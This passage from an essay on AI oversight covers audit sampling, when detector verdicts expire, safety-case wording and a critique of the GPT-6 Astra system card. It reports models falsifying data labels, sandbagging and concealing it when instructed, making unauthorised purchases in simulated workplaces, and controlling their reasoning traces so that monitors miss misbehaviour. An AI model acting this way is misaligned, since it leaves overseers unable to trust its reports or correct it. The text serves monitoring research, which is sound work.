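A second signal makes the audits more efficient. The automatic check from the earlier example flags 70% of faked work and 30% of honest work, whatever the form. The overseer could first audit the 318 form C reports that the check flags, which include 21 fakes, and then use the remaining 702 audits on flagged form B reports. This catches about 37 fakes with the same 1,020 audits.

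Some audits should still be random, because an overseer who checks only form C never learns how many fakes take the other forms. OpenAI similarly sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

In the three-form example, a 5% sample of the 8,980 unflagged reports would contain about 449 reports, including three or four of the 70 missed fakes. If the overseer found three, the total number missed could plausibly be from about 12 to 175. A sample this size can reveal a large failure but can only roughly estimate a small one. OpenAI also sends its sample to a language model first, so the sample exposes only cases that the model can recognise. Checking some of the sampled reports against real outcomes would remove that limit.

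### When a verdict expires

A verdict applies to one distribution of cases, and a newly trained agent produces a different one. The size of the change limits how wrong the verdict can become. Suppose the inputs from good cases and the inputs from bad cases each shift by a TV of 0.1. A detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate can then each rise by up to 10 percentage points, so a balanced error of 20% could become 30%. The TV between good and bad inputs can change by up to 0.2 in either direction, so two inseparable behaviours could become partly separable.

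Some verdicts last longer than others. If software sends the same message after every run, the argument for inseparability holds for any agent until someone changes the software. A trained detector may stop working after the agent's next training run. An undetermined verdict can become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because someone may build a stronger detector.

OpenAI's assessments of reasoning traces show how quickly a verdict can become outdated. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' ability to control their own traces was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much greater control. Researchers told models to follow rules such as writing their reasoning only in lower-case letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6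 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The March assessment may have been right for the models it covered, but it no longer described the newest one.

Even a different prompt can change the distribution. The card describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

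Several events should trigger a retest:

- Developers change the agent's training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports concern that changes in training procedure, data sources and scale could make traces harder to monitor. Accidents count too. After some of its reward programs had read models' traces by mistake, OpenAI examined whether this had damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis.
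- The agent gets new tools, instructions or longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.
- The input changes, for example because a new version of the software shortens the log.
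- Random audits find more missed cases than the last test predicted.
- A much stronger detector becomes available.

The overseer needs fresh labels because the signal can become worthless without any visible change in the inputs. Suppose the agent in the audit example learns to give its faked reports the same mix of forms as its honest ones. The signal would then be worthless, but the number of form C reports would fall only from 1,020 to 1,000 in 10,000, which is less than the usual variation between samples.

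Repeating the same tests makes a decline easier to notice. OpenAI has added results from one set of monitorability tests to its system cards for several earlier models, and released data and code so that other developers can run many of the same tests. It now measures monitorability during training and before release. But a fixed set of tests can become outdated, so some of the cases need to come from the new agent's actual work.

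### Wording a claim for a safety document

Developers increasingly use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Anthropic adopts a definition by the UK's AI Safety Institute, under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". A claim about a detector needs similar limits. An overseer might write:

> We tested 14 detectors on one final report from each of 400 tasks assigned in September 2026. Half the reports were false, according to hidden tests. The detector we had chosen using separate cases had a balanced error of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 43%. We use its score only to decide which reports to audit. We will repeat the test whenever we retrain the agent or change its tools.

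A reader can tell from this what the detector received, where the labels came from and when the result stops applying. The overseer also doesn't claim that 38% is the lowest possible error. This version of the claim is faulty:

> Fourteen detectors failed to identify false reports reliably. False and accurate reports are therefore indistinguishable, and monitoring cannot help.

The first sentence may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. An error of 38% shows that the reports are partly distinguishable, since guessing would give 50%. The last part leaves out audits and other channels.

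Many published arguments lack the necessary details. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that many don't state how recent their evidence is or what it covers. At most 10% link their claims to monitoring in use and to decisions about the system. A better example is the review reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in which two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI later said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes.

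When a monitor raises no alarms, what the overseer can claim also depends on the share of bad sessions the monitor catches. Suppose it raises no alarms in 30,000 independent sessions. If it catches every bad session, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one session in 10,000 is bad. If it catches 30% of them, the limit is only about one in 3,000. If nobody knows what share it catches, the absence of alarms sets no limit on the rate of bad sessions.

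*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety argument that relies partly on what is absent from a model's written reasoning. A developer would first establish that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning. The absence of certain thoughts from its trace could then be strong evidence of safety. Developers have to repeat the first step for each model, because models differ in how much they can do without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without it, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of solving maths problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra has the same chance on problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

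### Checking the GPT-6 Astra system card

The Astra card contains arguments based on both a monitor's failures and its alarms. OpenAI reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and attributes the misses to several causes. Most of the overall decline in monitorability came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, and on three tests the gap largely closed when the two models' traces were longer and similar in length. On short traces from impossible coding tasks, the main problem was the monitor's boundary between acceptable and suspicious behaviour. In a test of whether the model asked for consent, most of the misses OpenAI reviewed by hand were disagreements between the monitor and the program that assigned the labels.

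These causes require different remedies. A better cut-off may fix the coding result, and correcting the labels may fix the consent result. Neither change will help a monitor that receives an empty trace and has no other evidence about the case. Averaging all the tests into one score would have hidden these differences. However, OpenAI used only one monitor model throughout, so a stronger one might still find evidence in some of the short traces.

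The card also makes a cautious claim about sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. OpenAI notes that it may not be possible to tell from actions alone whether poor performance is deliberate. When it instructed models to sandbag and conceal it on a multiple-choice test, the first stage of its production monitoring caught almost none of the cases, whereas a specialised monitor of reasoning traces caught nearly all of Sol's but few of Astra's. This suggests that the production monitor was weak for Sol, though a high catch rate is weak evidence without the false-alarm rate. The verdict for Astra is undetermined. OpenAI concludes that "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", a claim about its present monitors that fits the table.

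OpenAI's use of alarm counts is more open to question. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. But if the monitor caught 80% of serious cases by Sol and only 37% by Astra, and false alarms were rare, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. OpenAI can't rule this out from the counts alone, and the card reports that Astra is generally harder to monitor even when the monitor sees both its reasoning and its actions.

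Other results make it more likely that the improvement is real, and they are better evidence than the number of alarms. OpenAI found that monitors can recognise highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning. In simulated workplaces, 3.4% of Astra's runs had unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. However, Astra may behave differently when it suspects a test.

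The card overstates its evidence when it suggests that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside an unrelated trace. OpenAI asked the model to secretly solve difficult maths problems during coding work, and a monitor detected the maths every time. Mahran argues that a model's behaviour can't establish that it lacks an ability unless we assume it cooperated with the test. That assumption needs its own evidence, since OpenAI also found that Astra can conceal deliberate underperformance. The card's opening summary makes the safer claim that OpenAI has "not seen evidence" of such hidden reasoning.
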